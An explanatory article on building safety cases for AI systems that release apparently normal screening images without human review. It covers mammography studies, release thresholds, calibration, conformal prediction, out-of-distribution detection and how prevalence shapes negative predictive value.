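# Safety cases for letting AI act alone only on the easy cases

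## What does it mean to let AI act alone on the easy cases?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems close the cases that look clearly normal without human review and pass the rest to a person. Developers and health services have tried this in medical screening, which tests people without symptoms for early signs of disease. The images screened include cervical slides, photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and mammograms (X-rays of the breast). A screening programme that hands over these decisions needs good reason to believe that patients will not come to harm. Engineers call a written argument of this kind, backed by evidence, a safety case.

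*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German screening programme checks women for breast cancer. Each woman has four images taken, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound. Of every 1,000 women in the study, the programme recalled about 42, took a biopsy from about 10 and diagnosed breast cancer in about 6.

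Now suppose that the images go first to an AI system, which scores how suspicious they look. If the score is below a set value, called the release threshold, the system releases the case, meaning it closes the case as normal without a human looking at it. Otherwise it defers the case to human readers, who handle it in the usual way. "Normal" is the only verdict the system can give alone, so it cannot diagnose cancer or recall anyone. This makes its two possible errors very unequal. Deferring a normal case wastes some reading time, but releasing an abnormal one can delay a woman's diagnosis, and nobody is placed to catch the mistake.

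### Other ways to use AI in reading

In *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025) asked 40 Australian women of screening age about four arrangements. In the first, decision support, two radiologists read every mammogram and use the AI as a tool, for example to mark a suspicious region. In the second, the AI replaces one of the two radiologists, so one person still sees every image. Vara, the Berlin company whose software the German study used, received a European certificate for this kind of independent second reading in October 2025. The third, triage, as presented to the women, is the release-or-defer arrangement. In the fourth, the AI works alone and decides every case, including the difficult and suspicious ones.

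AI releases a case when no human reads it; if someone still does, the AI is only assisting. In the German study, the software tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal, but radiologists still read those examinations and could overrule the software. They spent a median of 16 seconds on each, against 30 for examinations without a tag. A programme that uses an AI score to choose between one human reader and two is also using AI as assistance, because a human still reads every examination. Vara has since obtained Europe's first authorisation for release in mammography, MedTech Dive reported.

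The women in the Australian study all rejected AI working alone. Triage divided them more than any other option. Those in favour thought that human control could mean having radiologists read the complex, high-risk mammograms. Those against wanted a human decision on every mammogram, and evidence of safety did not change their minds. Some suggested that radiologists should check a sample of the cases that the AI had read alone. Popic and colleagues recruited a small group and showed them evidence from 2022, so the balance of opinion may well have shifted. But some of the women objected to the absence of a person regardless of accuracy, and even a good safety case cannot resolve that objection.

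### The accuracy measures

To define the measures, suppose that 1,000 women attend screening, ten of them have breast cancer, and the AI releases 595 cases.

| | Released by the AI | Deferred to a reader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| No cancer | 594 | 396 | 990 |
| Total | 595 | 405 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of people in a population who have the condition: here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The release rate is the share of all cases that the AI releases, 59.5%. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that the system does not release, nine out of ten, or 90%. Specificity is the share of normal cases that it does release, 594 out of 990, or 60%. (In most medical writing these two words describe a final verdict on the patient. For a release-or-defer system they describe only the sorting.)

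Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of released cases that are truly normal. Here it is 594 out of 595, or 99.8%, so about 0.2% of released cases were missed cancers. Sensitivity reflects the same single missed cancer but is measured against all cancers, one in ten of which the system released. A developer could truthfully cite the first figure and a critic the second. NPV also depends on prevalence, so a figure from one population may not hold in another.

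All of these numbers depend on a reference standard, the method used to decide which cases were really abnormal, such as biopsy, the consensus of an expert panel, or several years of follow-up. In the German study, doctors confirmed 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, about one in 5,800. They found those cancers because radiologists had read the images, so 45 is a minimum that excludes any cancer both the software and the radiologists missed. For some conditions, the right answer is in dispute. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, note that even expert panels do not always agree on how aggressive a prostate tumour looks under the microscope.

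### Why the arrangement appeals

Most screening work consists of confirming that nothing is wrong. The German programme found no cancer in more than 99% of women, and about 96% never needed a recall. The share of chest X-rays that show disease varies more, and *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20%.

Most organised screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram, though *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* notes a global shortage of radiologists. Recent guidelines add to the workload by also recommending screening for women in their forties and early seventies. Workloads have grown outside screening too, and *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites a 60% rise for academic radiologists between 2008 and 2020.

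Division of labour is another argument for letting AI act alone on the easy cases. A system that is worse than a radiologist over all cases may still be reliable on those where its score is extreme. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, a report in the radiology press, gives figures from a retrospective German study that tested this idea on mammograms. The software alone caught 84.6% of cancers and the average radiologist 87.2%. When the software cleared the mammograms it classed as normal with high confidence and assisted the radiologist with the rest, together they caught 89.8% and raised fewer false alarms than either did alone.

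That result is encouraging, but it does not show that release improves detection. When the AI closes a case that no radiologist has read, the only possible effect on detection is to miss a cancer that a radiologist would have found. The extra cancers found by such a combination must come from the deferred cases, either because the AI helps radiologists read them or because radiologists do better with fewer images to read. Release directly saves reading time, though somewhat less than the release rate suggests, because easy cases are quick to read. In the German study, radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, releasing the 59% of examinations tagged normal in the AI-supported group would save a little under half of the reading time.

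### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects them, and people leave it out more often than the other two. For the mammogram, the claim might be that fewer than one released case in 5,000 contains a cancer, and the evidence might be a trial in another region. The argument would have to explain why results from that region are relevant to this one.

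The claim must also specify the context: the clinics, X-ray machines, age groups, software version and release threshold. If any of these changes, the old evidence may no longer support the claim.

Safety cases come from industries in which a single accident can kill many people. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* traces their first use to nuclear power. In Britain they spread after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts that the public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) compared practice in six industries and found that a common change in regulation lay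 behind it. Regulators had once prescribed technical rules and checked compliance, but increasingly they set goals and left operators to demonstrate that they had met them.

An official British review in 2009 blamed poor safety cases for encouraging a "tick-box" attitude that contributed to accidents. Sujan and colleagues found little evidence on whether safety cases work as a regulatory tool, and concluded that healthcare might do better to use them to expose risks than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable. That seems the right use here too, because an argument written out step by step gives a sceptic specific claims to challenge.

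England already asks for safety cases for health software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains the two standards, which were introduced in 2009 and last updated in 2018. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other care organisations that deploy their products. Manufacturers must appoint a clinical safety officer and maintain safety documents, including a hazard log, which is a running record of what could go wrong and what prevents it. Health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than compliance. In 2025 NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards, and every group identified the governance of AI as a gap. A public consultation on revising the standards closed in September 2026.

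Jia and colleagues show what a safety case looks like for software that helps pathologists find prostate cancer on biopsy slides at an NHS site. They mapped each step from biopsy to diagnosis, asked what might be missing, late or incorrect at each one, and identified eight hazards. One was a false negative, where the software finds nothing suspicious on a slide with cancer. They rated it as unlikely but potentially fatal. They listed several controls against it: the manufacturer's testing, a safeguard against mixing up patients, additional staining of the tissue, training for pathologists, and the instruction that a pathologist makes the final decision. In a release-or-defer system, nobody reads the released cases, so the last two controls no longer apply to them and the others have to compensate.

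Engineers can check ordinary software against a detailed specification, but a learned system has none, because it acquired its behaviour from examples. The University of York's AMLAS method therefore extends the safety case to the data and the training. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) first set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Their running example is a self-driving car that has to stop at stop signs. For this they require the software to detect a sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it. They also require data that are relevant to the place of use, accurate, balanced and complete, but concede that the examples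 most important for safety are often the hardest to collect.

### Five claims

For a screening programme, the top claim of the safety case would be that releasing these cases in this programme is acceptably safe. That claim depends on five narrower claims, and it fails if any one of them fails.

1. Incoming cases resemble the tested ones. Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety argument holds only while its stated context holds. Vara itself names new hardware, sites with different workflows and changes in the screened age groups as reasons why performance may drift.

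2. The system rarely releases a serious abnormality. "Rarely" needs a number, in the way that the stop-sign requirement has one, and "serious" needs a list. A system can have an excellent average over all abnormalities and still release nearly every instance of one uncommon, dangerous kind.

3. The misses are no worse, in number or severity, than under current practice. Radiologists miss cancers too, so perfection is the wrong standard. But Lee and colleagues point out that the human baseline in such comparisons never went through formal certification either. Totals can also conceal an exchange. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, and detection in the AI-supported group still came out 16.7% above that in the control group. In that scenario the group loses 20 cancers that radiologists had caught despite a normal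 tag. A separate alert, which prompted radiologists to look again at suspicious images, had contributed to 204 diagnoses. The programme gains overall, while some women whose cancer a reader would have found go home with a normal result. A safety case has to say whether it counts that as "no worse".

4. Somebody would notice a deterioration in time. Under ordinary reading, a radiologist who disagrees with the software provides an early warning. Among released cases there is no such disagreement to observe. A missed cancer may come to light only as an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, by which time the system may have released many thousands of further cases.

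5. There is a working fallback. Vara says that its monitoring system returns a site to full radiologist reading when warning signals pass set limits. Somebody then has to do the reading. In the prostate study a failure of the software had negligible consequences, because the pathologists were reading every case already and could carry on without it. A programme that releases 595 cases in every 1,000 needs staff for only 405, and going back to full reading would multiply their work about two and a half times. If the programme has meanwhile let its readers go, or let their skills fade, the fallback exists only on paper.

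## How does a system decide that a case is easy?

A release-or-defer system treats a case as easy when the case scores below the release threshold. Software computes the score and people set the threshold, and a mistake in either can cause the system to release an abnormal case.

### From image to score

*Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography*, a summary from the Radiological Society of North America, describes one such system. A first model analyses each mammogram image separately. A second combines the results across views and breasts with earlier images, the woman's age and earlier radiologists' assessments to produce one probability of cancer for the whole examination. The developers used validation data, meaning cases with known outcomes, to set the release threshold so that 99% of the cancers diagnosed within 12 months would score above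 it.

When a system scores a case in parts, someone must choose how to combine the scores. For example, software may score each slice of a head CT scan separately. *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that a neuroradiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital wrote by hand. A scan counted as abnormal if at least three slices scored 0.9 or higher, and as normal if no more than one slice scored above 0.6. A person decided the rest. Under this rule, a scan with a small bleed visible on only one slice could count as normal, however high that slice scored.

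### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to decide. The reasoning carries over directly to release. Let p be the probability that a case is abnormal, R the cost of a human review and M the cost of a miss. Releasing the case costs nothing if it is normal and M if it is abnormal, so the expected cost is p × M. Deferring it costs R either way, provided that the reader finds whatever is there. Release is the cheaper choice when p × M is less than R, or

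p < R / M.

Suppose that preventing one miss is worth 10,000 reviews. The system should then release a case without review only if the probability of an abnormality is below 1 in 10,000. If it released 10,000 cases that each had a probability of 1 in 2,000, it would save 10,000 reviews but miss five abnormalities on average, and preventing those five misses would be worth 50,000 reviews.

Readers also miss some abnormalities, which raises the threshold a little. If they find only a share s of them, release prevents fewer detections and the condition becomes p < R / (s × M). At the 87.2% sensitivity of the average radiologist in the retrospective German study, the threshold rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8,700.

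The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration, and no experiment can determine the true one, because it depends on how much a society cares about a delayed diagnosis. But we can use the rule to work out how many reviews a given release policy treats as equivalent to one missed cancer. In the nationwide German study, about one in 5,800 of the examinations tagged as normal contained a confirmed cancer, so releasing them all would have made sense only if missing a cancer was considered less bad than having to do about 5,800 reviews. If it was considered as bad as 10,000 reviews, the programme would have had to lower the threshold and release fewer examinations.

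Many programmes will not want to put a number on the harm of a missed cancer. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared Chow's approach with two alternatives. A programme can set a maximum error rate for the cases the system decides and let it decide as many as possible within that limit, or it can set the share of cases the system decides and minimise the errors among them. The three authors proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which orders cases by expected loss and lets the system decide those below a cut-off. Setting a maximum miss rate therefore still implies a value for the harm of a miss, even if nobody has calculated it.

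### The curve of risk against release rate

Computer scientists call this approach selective classification. The system answers only some cases, and only those cases count towards its error rate. For a release-or-defer system, the main quantities are the release rate and the miss rate among released cases. Releasing cases in order of score, lowest first, gives a curve of miss rate against release rate. With a useful score, the curve starts near zero and rises to the prevalence when the system releases every case.

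*Triage with AI* gives two points on such a curve, from 114,229 screening mammograms taken between 2006 and 2023.

| Release threshold | Release rate | Cancers released | Of these, radiologists would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 |

The higher threshold maximises a standard index, the sum of sensitivity and specificity, and misses cancer in only 0.26% of the examinations it releases. But the rate is higher among the roughly 44,500 examinations that it releases and the lower threshold does not. These include 174 cancers, or one in about 256, compared with one in about 840 among the examinations released at the lower threshold. Counting only cancers that radiologists would have caught, releasing the additional examinations is worthwhile if missing one cancer is judged less bad than having to do about 400 more reviews. Even the lower threshold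 is worthwhile only if a miss is judged less bad than about 1,400 more reviews.

*Triage with AI* estimates that the lower threshold would cause no additional missed cancers overall. This assumes radiologists would find 30% more cancers among the deferred cases once the AI handled the rest. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how radiologists will behave, which the scores cannot confirm.

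### Why the score must be calibrated

Chow's rule compares a probability with a cost ratio, so the score must be a calibrated probability. For example, about 1% of all cases that score 1% should turn out to be abnormal. Many systems give higher scores to more suspicious cases, but those scores aren't calibrated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

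*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the estimated probability only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the rule accepts anything above 0.8, then 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But the correct side is hard to determine when the threshold for release is a 1 in 10,000 risk of error. A system that reports a risk of 1 in 10,000 when the true risk is 1 in 1,000 is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet it releases cases ten times as risky as intended. An average measure of calibration would barely reflect this error.

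Developers can avoid the problem by ignoring what the score means and choosing the threshold from observed outcomes, as in the system built for 99% sensitivity. This requires only that the score put cases in a good order. But the threshold is then specific to the data and equipment used to set it. DeVries, in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, reports that a software upgrade to mammography equipment tripled the share of women whom a commercial AI would have recalled. Resetting the decision threshold reduced that share from 47.7% to 13.0%. The upgrade raised the scores, which made extra work. A change that lowered them would release more cases without anyone reading them.

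Calibration rescales the scores without changing their order, so a cancer that scored lower than most healthy breasts will still score lower afterwards.

### Confident errors

Some developers add a measure of certainty to the score. In a study of 41,469 Dutch mammograms by Verboom and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the AI decided alone, whether the result was positive or negative, only when its prediction was confident. Two radiologists read the rest. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists still had to read 61.9% of examinations and that the AI was more accurate when it was certain. Healthcare in Europe shows the one cancer found at screening that the AI would have missed under this scheme, in a 52-year-old woman. In RSNA's press release, the study's author said "We're not there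 yet" about sending women home without a radiologist's reading.

Confidence worked reasonably well there, but it can fail badly. The most recent evidence comes from *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight vision-language models on 3,888 slices from brain MRI scans. These general-purpose systems take an image and a question and reply in text. Some slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and others from healthy volunteers. For each slice, the model had to answer whether the image showed a tumour or gross abnormality and give its confidence from 0 to 100.

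The researchers then used the correct answers to test every possible confidence threshold. On the glioma patients, no threshold brought any model's error rate on the remaining answers down to 5%. MedGemma-4B's confidence averaged 95%, though it missed more than half of the lesions. Qwen3.6-27B found nearly twice as large a share of the largest lesions as of the smallest, but its average confidence rose only from 95% to 96%. Filtering out low-confidence answers would therefore have caught few of the small lesions the model was most likely to miss. A release system acts only on "no" answers, and for every model, at least 54% of those were wrong on glioma patients.

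InternVL2.5-8B correctly called 95.7% of the healthy volunteers' slices normal, so it met the 5% target without deferring anything. A hospital that had tested it only on healthy brains would have thought it one of the safest models, but it missed 58% of lesions in the glioma patients.

Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable answers, because the reference outlines were drawn using several types of MRI image, and a lesion may not be visible on the one slice shown. But all four models tested on only large lesions and normal slices far from any lesion still fell short of the 5% target. A more important reservation is that these models state their confidence in words and were not built for screening. A dedicated mammography system produces a score trained on known outcomes, which is probably a better signal.

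Other studies suggest that training can improve the calibration of vision-language models, but that size alone does not. Byun (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found overconfidence in three model families, and neither larger models nor different prompts removed it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reports much better results from a model built to give calibrated probabilities. On one task, the area under the curve plotting its error against the share of cases it answered fell from 0.2474 to 0.0126. However, that area averages over every possible threshold, so it does not give the error at the single threshold a screening programme would use.

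Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, asked how many answers a hospital could accept unread while guaranteeing a maximum error rate. Accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 exceeded a 20% error limit in 12 of 28 combinations of model, test set and confidence measure. The best-calibrated measure was less useful than simpler ones on one test set, where it allowed a guarantee for 7.6% of answers and they allowed 11.5%. Training a confidence measure on part of a set of 1,000 locally labelled questions raised the share of answers it could guarantee from 6.8% to 37.6%. But no method could guarantee an error rate of 5%, which is still far too high for releasing patients.

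### Confidence is not familiarity

A classifier can be confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that diagnostic systems still output a probability for an irrelevant image unless something screens it out first. Developers therefore add out-of-distribution detectors, which flag unfamiliar inputs, and defer the flagged cases.

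In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual detectors cannot reliably identify inputs unlike the training data. They give the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs, which learns only the features that separate the two. If it is given a photograph of an aeroplane that happens to have some of the features that indicate a dog, it will confidently label the aeroplane a dog.

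One family of detectors measures how uncertain the classifier is about which of its known labels applies. This measure doesn't distinguish doubt about which label is right from doubt about whether any label applies. A familiar photograph that contains two objects makes the classifier uncertain, while an unfamiliar one may not. Across 14 image classifiers, detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

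A second family of methods measures how far the image lies from the training images, using the features the classifier has learned. This fails when the classifier never learned the feature that matters. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector could pick out dogs. Dogs and cats overlapped almost completely in the learned features, because the classifier had never needed to tell them apart in training. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

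The obvious repairs did not solve the problem:

- Training the classifier to be unsure about a collection of strange images improved detection of most other strange images. But accuracy on altered versions of familiar images, such as noisy ones, fell by more than 10%.
- Adding a class for "anything else" helped only when the strange images in training resembled those met later. A classifier trained with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" recognised bottles and cans as strange, but not hamsters or mice.
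- Averaging over many plausible versions of the model became less useful as the training data grew, because the versions came to agree.
- Larger models improved slowly. Even the largest one tested left some unfamiliar images that no detector could have separated by its features.

These experiments used everyday photographs, which vary more than medical images. *A Comparative Study* points out that hospitals take medical images with dedicated devices under standardised conditions, which should make a grossly wrong input, such as an image of another organ, easier to catch. In screening, an uncommon cancer that was absent from the training data is harder to catch. Apart from the cancer, the image is an ordinary mammogram, so a detector is unlikely to reject it. A safety case can reasonably cite such a detector as protection against wrong inputs, but not as evidence that the system will defer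 rare diseases.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a statistical guarantee to a score, even if the score is badly calibrated. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction, which needs only one round of training.

1. Set aside n calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training.
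2. For each case, take one minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. This number is large when the model was badly wrong.
3. Choose an error allowance α, for example 0.10. Sort the numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 31 cases, that is the 29th. Call it q.
4. For a new case, list every answer for which one minus its probability is at most q.

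Suppose q is 0.6 and a new case has a 30% probability of being abnormal. "Normal" scores 0.3 and goes on the list, while "abnormal" scores 0.7 and stays off. If the probability were 50%, both answers would score 0.5 and go on the list. If the calibration cases and the new case come from the same population, in the sense that their order carries no information, the list will contain the true answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. The share of cases whose list contains the true answer is called the coverage.

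In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the list to choose an action. The system releases the case if the list contains only "normal", flags it for urgent attention if the list contains only "abnormal", and defers if the list contains both answers or neither. They count flagged cases as human review because a person still has to read them.

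The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, whereas a hospital would normally calibrate once and use the result for months. Kladny and colleagues tested how much this matters on images of colon tissue, with a coverage target of 90%. With only ten calibration cases, 19% of calibrations gave coverage below 85%. With 200 cases, the problem disappeared.

### Why 90% coverage protects abnormal cases weakly

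An overall guarantee permits errors on 10% of cases but does not restrict which ones. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 228 are abnormal. The guarantee allows 100 errors, and all 100 may fall on abnormal patients. Only 128 of the 228, or 56.1%, would then be sure of having "abnormal" on their list. In general, if π is the prevalence, the coverage of abnormal cases is at least

1 − α / π,

or zero if that is negative. At a prevalence of 0.8%, which is typical of breast screening, only eight patients in 1,000 are abnormal. The system could get all eight wrong and still have 92 errors to spare, so the guarantee gives them no protection at all. To ensure 90% coverage of abnormal cases at that prevalence, α would have to be 0.0008.

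Results close to the formula's worst case can occur. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) applied the method to synthetic passport photographs, checking each against 14 rules. Overall coverage was about 90%, but it averaged 37% for photographs that broke one particular rule.

The usual remedy is to calibrate each class separately, with one cut-off computed from normal cases and another from abnormal ones. This brought the average coverage of violations to between 89% and 92% for every rule. But simpler rules with tuned thresholds made better decisions, rejecting fewer acceptable photographs while triggering about as many retakes.

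### The 2026 audit

In an audit published in May 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues (a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied unfamiliar inputs) measured what happens to abnormal cases when a system acts on these lists. Their models predict whether a patient with non-small-cell lung cancer will die within 24 months, so a death counts as an abnormal case. They trained the models on 420 patients, 59.8% of whom died within that time, and then applied them to 123 patients from another collection, 28 of whom (22.8%) died.

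Scores learned where most patients died need correcting where most survived. The researchers used 31 of the 123 patients to shift all the scores until their average matched the death rate. They used another 31 to calibrate the cut-offs and the remaining 61 to count errors, and repeated the random division 200 times. For the model based on clinical information, with α at 0.10, the averages were:

| Method | Patients sent to human review | Patients who died that the system released |
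|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, original scores | 100% | 0% |
| One cut-off, corrected scores | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate cut-offs for each class | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The correction cut the review work by more than half and lowered overall coverage from 91.7% to 91.0%. Coverage among the patients who died fell from 100% to 61.0%, but anyone who checked only the review work and overall coverage would have approved the change.

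This result can also occur without the correction. A second model, based on features measured from the scans, released about 41% of the patients who died, both with and without corrected scores. For both models, most of the patients whose cases were used to set the single cut-off had survived.

Separate cut-offs avoided nearly all of these releases, but mainly by sending almost everyone to review. With α at 0.10, the method needs at least nine abnormal calibration cases. With fewer, it sets the cut-off to infinity, so "abnormal" stays on every list and the system can release nobody. With eight, for example, a new abnormal case from the same population has a one-in-nine chance of having the worst score of the nine. That is 11%, more than the 10% allowed, so even a cut-off at the worst earlier score is not strict enough. With nine earlier cases, the chance is one in ten, so that cut-off can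 be used.

Calibration groups of 31 patients contained about seven deaths on average, and eight or fewer in 76.6% of divisions. At a prevalence of 0.8%, a programme would need about 1,125 calibration cases to expect nine abnormal ones, and far more to draw any conclusion about one rare type of abnormality.

Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the high review rate to the shortage of deaths, but that is probably only part of the explanation. When they enlarged the calibration group to 61 patients, only 1% of divisions had too few deaths, yet 85.1% of patients still went to review. With between nine and 18 deaths, the cut-off is still the single worst score, so one unexpected death can set it for everybody. The clinical model was also weak, scoring 0.689 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A better model would presumably leave more patients safe to release. Shortage and ambiguity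 also occur in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), where separate calibration left both outcomes on the list for 72.7% of predictions.

The audit's exact percentages deserve little weight. Each test group contained about 14 deaths, so a single patient moved the result by seven percentage points. In the worst 5% of divisions, the corrected rule released at least 77% of the patients who died. All 200 divisions reused the same 123 people, so they test how sensitive the result is to the split and are not 200 separate studies. The researchers had also excluded 88 of the original 211 patients because their data were incomplete or their follow-up ended too early. Predicting death in people known to have cancer is also a different task from finding cancer in people without symptoms. The audit shows that a rule can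 have good overall coverage and reduce workload while still making many dangerous releases, but it cannot show how often that would happen in screening.

### Guaranteeing the released group directly

A programme can also require a guarantee for the group it releases. For head CT, Angelopoulos and colleagues used recent scans from the hospital concerned to choose thresholds that guarantee a minimum negative predictive value (NPV). Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* similarly controls the error rate among the patients a system acts on. Such a guarantee is closer to what a safety case needs, but the target has to suit the prevalence. Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed for an NPV of 95%, but at a prevalence of 0.8% a system that released everyone would reach 99.2%.

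Such guarantees still require calibration cases that resemble future patients, and these are hardest to find for rare conditions. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested thresholds on patients whose diagnoses were absent from the calibration data. Depending on the set-up, the error rate exceeded its limit in 11% to 44% of trials, compared with 13% to 23% when the test divided patients at random.

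The calibration labels must also be correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated their system on scans labelled from routine radiology reports, and it met its NPV target on other scans from the same set. It missed that target on a second set of 827 scans, which a neuroradiologist with over 30 years' experience had examined with particular care. Their explanation is that some scans with missed abnormalities had been labelled normal in the calibration data, so the released group seemed to contain fewer abnormal scans than it did.

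## What does a high negative predictive value prove when prevalence changes?

The same software, with the same release threshold, can have a negative predictive value (NPV) of 99.9% in one clinic and 84% in another, because the disease is more common in the second. A safety case that cites an NPV therefore has to give the prevalence that goes with it.

### From sensitivity and specificity to NPV

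Let π again be the prevalence. As a share of all cases, the system releases (1 − sensitivity) × π that are abnormal and specificity × (1 − π) that are normal. Dividing the normal releases by all releases gives the NPV:

NPV = specificity × (1 − π) / [specificity × (1 − π) + (1 − sensitivity) × π]

Suppose a system has 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity. At a prevalence of 0.8%, typical of breast screening, eight of every 1,000 women have cancer and 992 do not. The system releases 5% of the eight, or 0.4 on average, and 60% of the 992, or 595.2. Its NPV is 595.2 / 595.6, or 99.93%. The table repeats the calculation for populations in which the disease is more common.

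| Prevalence | Cases released per 1,000 screened | Abnormal cases among them | NPV | Misses per 1,000 released | NPV if everyone were released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 596 | 0.4 | 99.9% | 0.7 | 99.2% |
| 5% | 573 | 2.5 | 99.6% | 4.4 | 95% |
| 30% | 435 | 15 | 96.6% | 34 | 70% |
| 70% | 215 | 35 | 84% | 163 | 30% |

The calculation is shorter in odds, the number of abnormal cases divided by the number of normal ones. The system releases 5% of abnormal cases and 60% of normal cases, so the odds among released cases are the original odds multiplied by 0.05 / 0.60, or one-twelfth. This multiplier, the negative likelihood ratio, is a property of the system, so a release divides the odds of disease by twelve in all four rows, whatever the population's original odds. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how high the risk was to begin with.

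In the first row, one in every 1,489 cases the system releases is abnormal. In the other rows, the rate is one in 229, one in 29 and one in six. A programme that considers missing one abnormal case as bad as 1,000 extra reviews could justify releasing the whole group only in the first population.

### How a useless system can reach 99%

As the last column shows, releasing everybody at a prevalence of 0.8% gives an NPV of 99.2%. Releasing 60% of women at random gives the same NPV. A system with an NPV of 99.0% would be worse than random, because ten in every 1,000 women it released would have cancer, compared with eight in every 1,000 women screened. Even a system that released half of the women who have cancer would reach an NPV of 99.3% if its specificity were 60%.

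NPV can also mislead at high prevalence, by making a useful test look poor. At a prevalence of 70%, releasing everyone would give an NPV of 30%, so a test with an NPV of 84% is better than it sounds.

Anyone who quotes an NPV should therefore also give the sensitivity, the number of misses per 1,000 released cases, and what that number would be if every case were released. For the system in the table, a breast screening programme would report a sensitivity of 95% and 0.7 missed cancers per 1,000 women released, compared with eight per 1,000 if every woman were released.

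The number of released cases matters too. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes a system that advises whether a thyroid lump needs a biopsy. On 614 images from an outside collection, it advised against biopsy for six. All six were benign, which gives an NPV of 100%. Judging by the study's other figures, about 39% of the images showed cancer, so six images picked at random would all have been benign about one time in 20. The study describes the 100% as statistically imprecise.

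### What changes prevalence

Prevalence depends heavily on how patients are selected for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Some countries invite people straight to colonoscopy. Others first send a faecal immunochemical test (FIT) for hidden blood in the stool and examine only those who test positive. *Definition of competence standards for optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps*, from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, gives simulated results for both groups. Its figures imply that about a third of the tiny growths in the lower bowel were potentially precancerous among people invited directly, and about 60% among those with a positive FIT.

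Prevalence also depends on age and screening history. Breast cancer becomes more common as women get older, so extending a programme to women in their forties lowers prevalence and extending it to women in their seventies raises it. A first screening round finds disease that has built up over many years, whereas a repeat round mainly finds what has appeared or grown since the last one. A system tested on repeat attenders will therefore have a lower NPV among first-time attenders, even if it detects the disease equally well in both groups.

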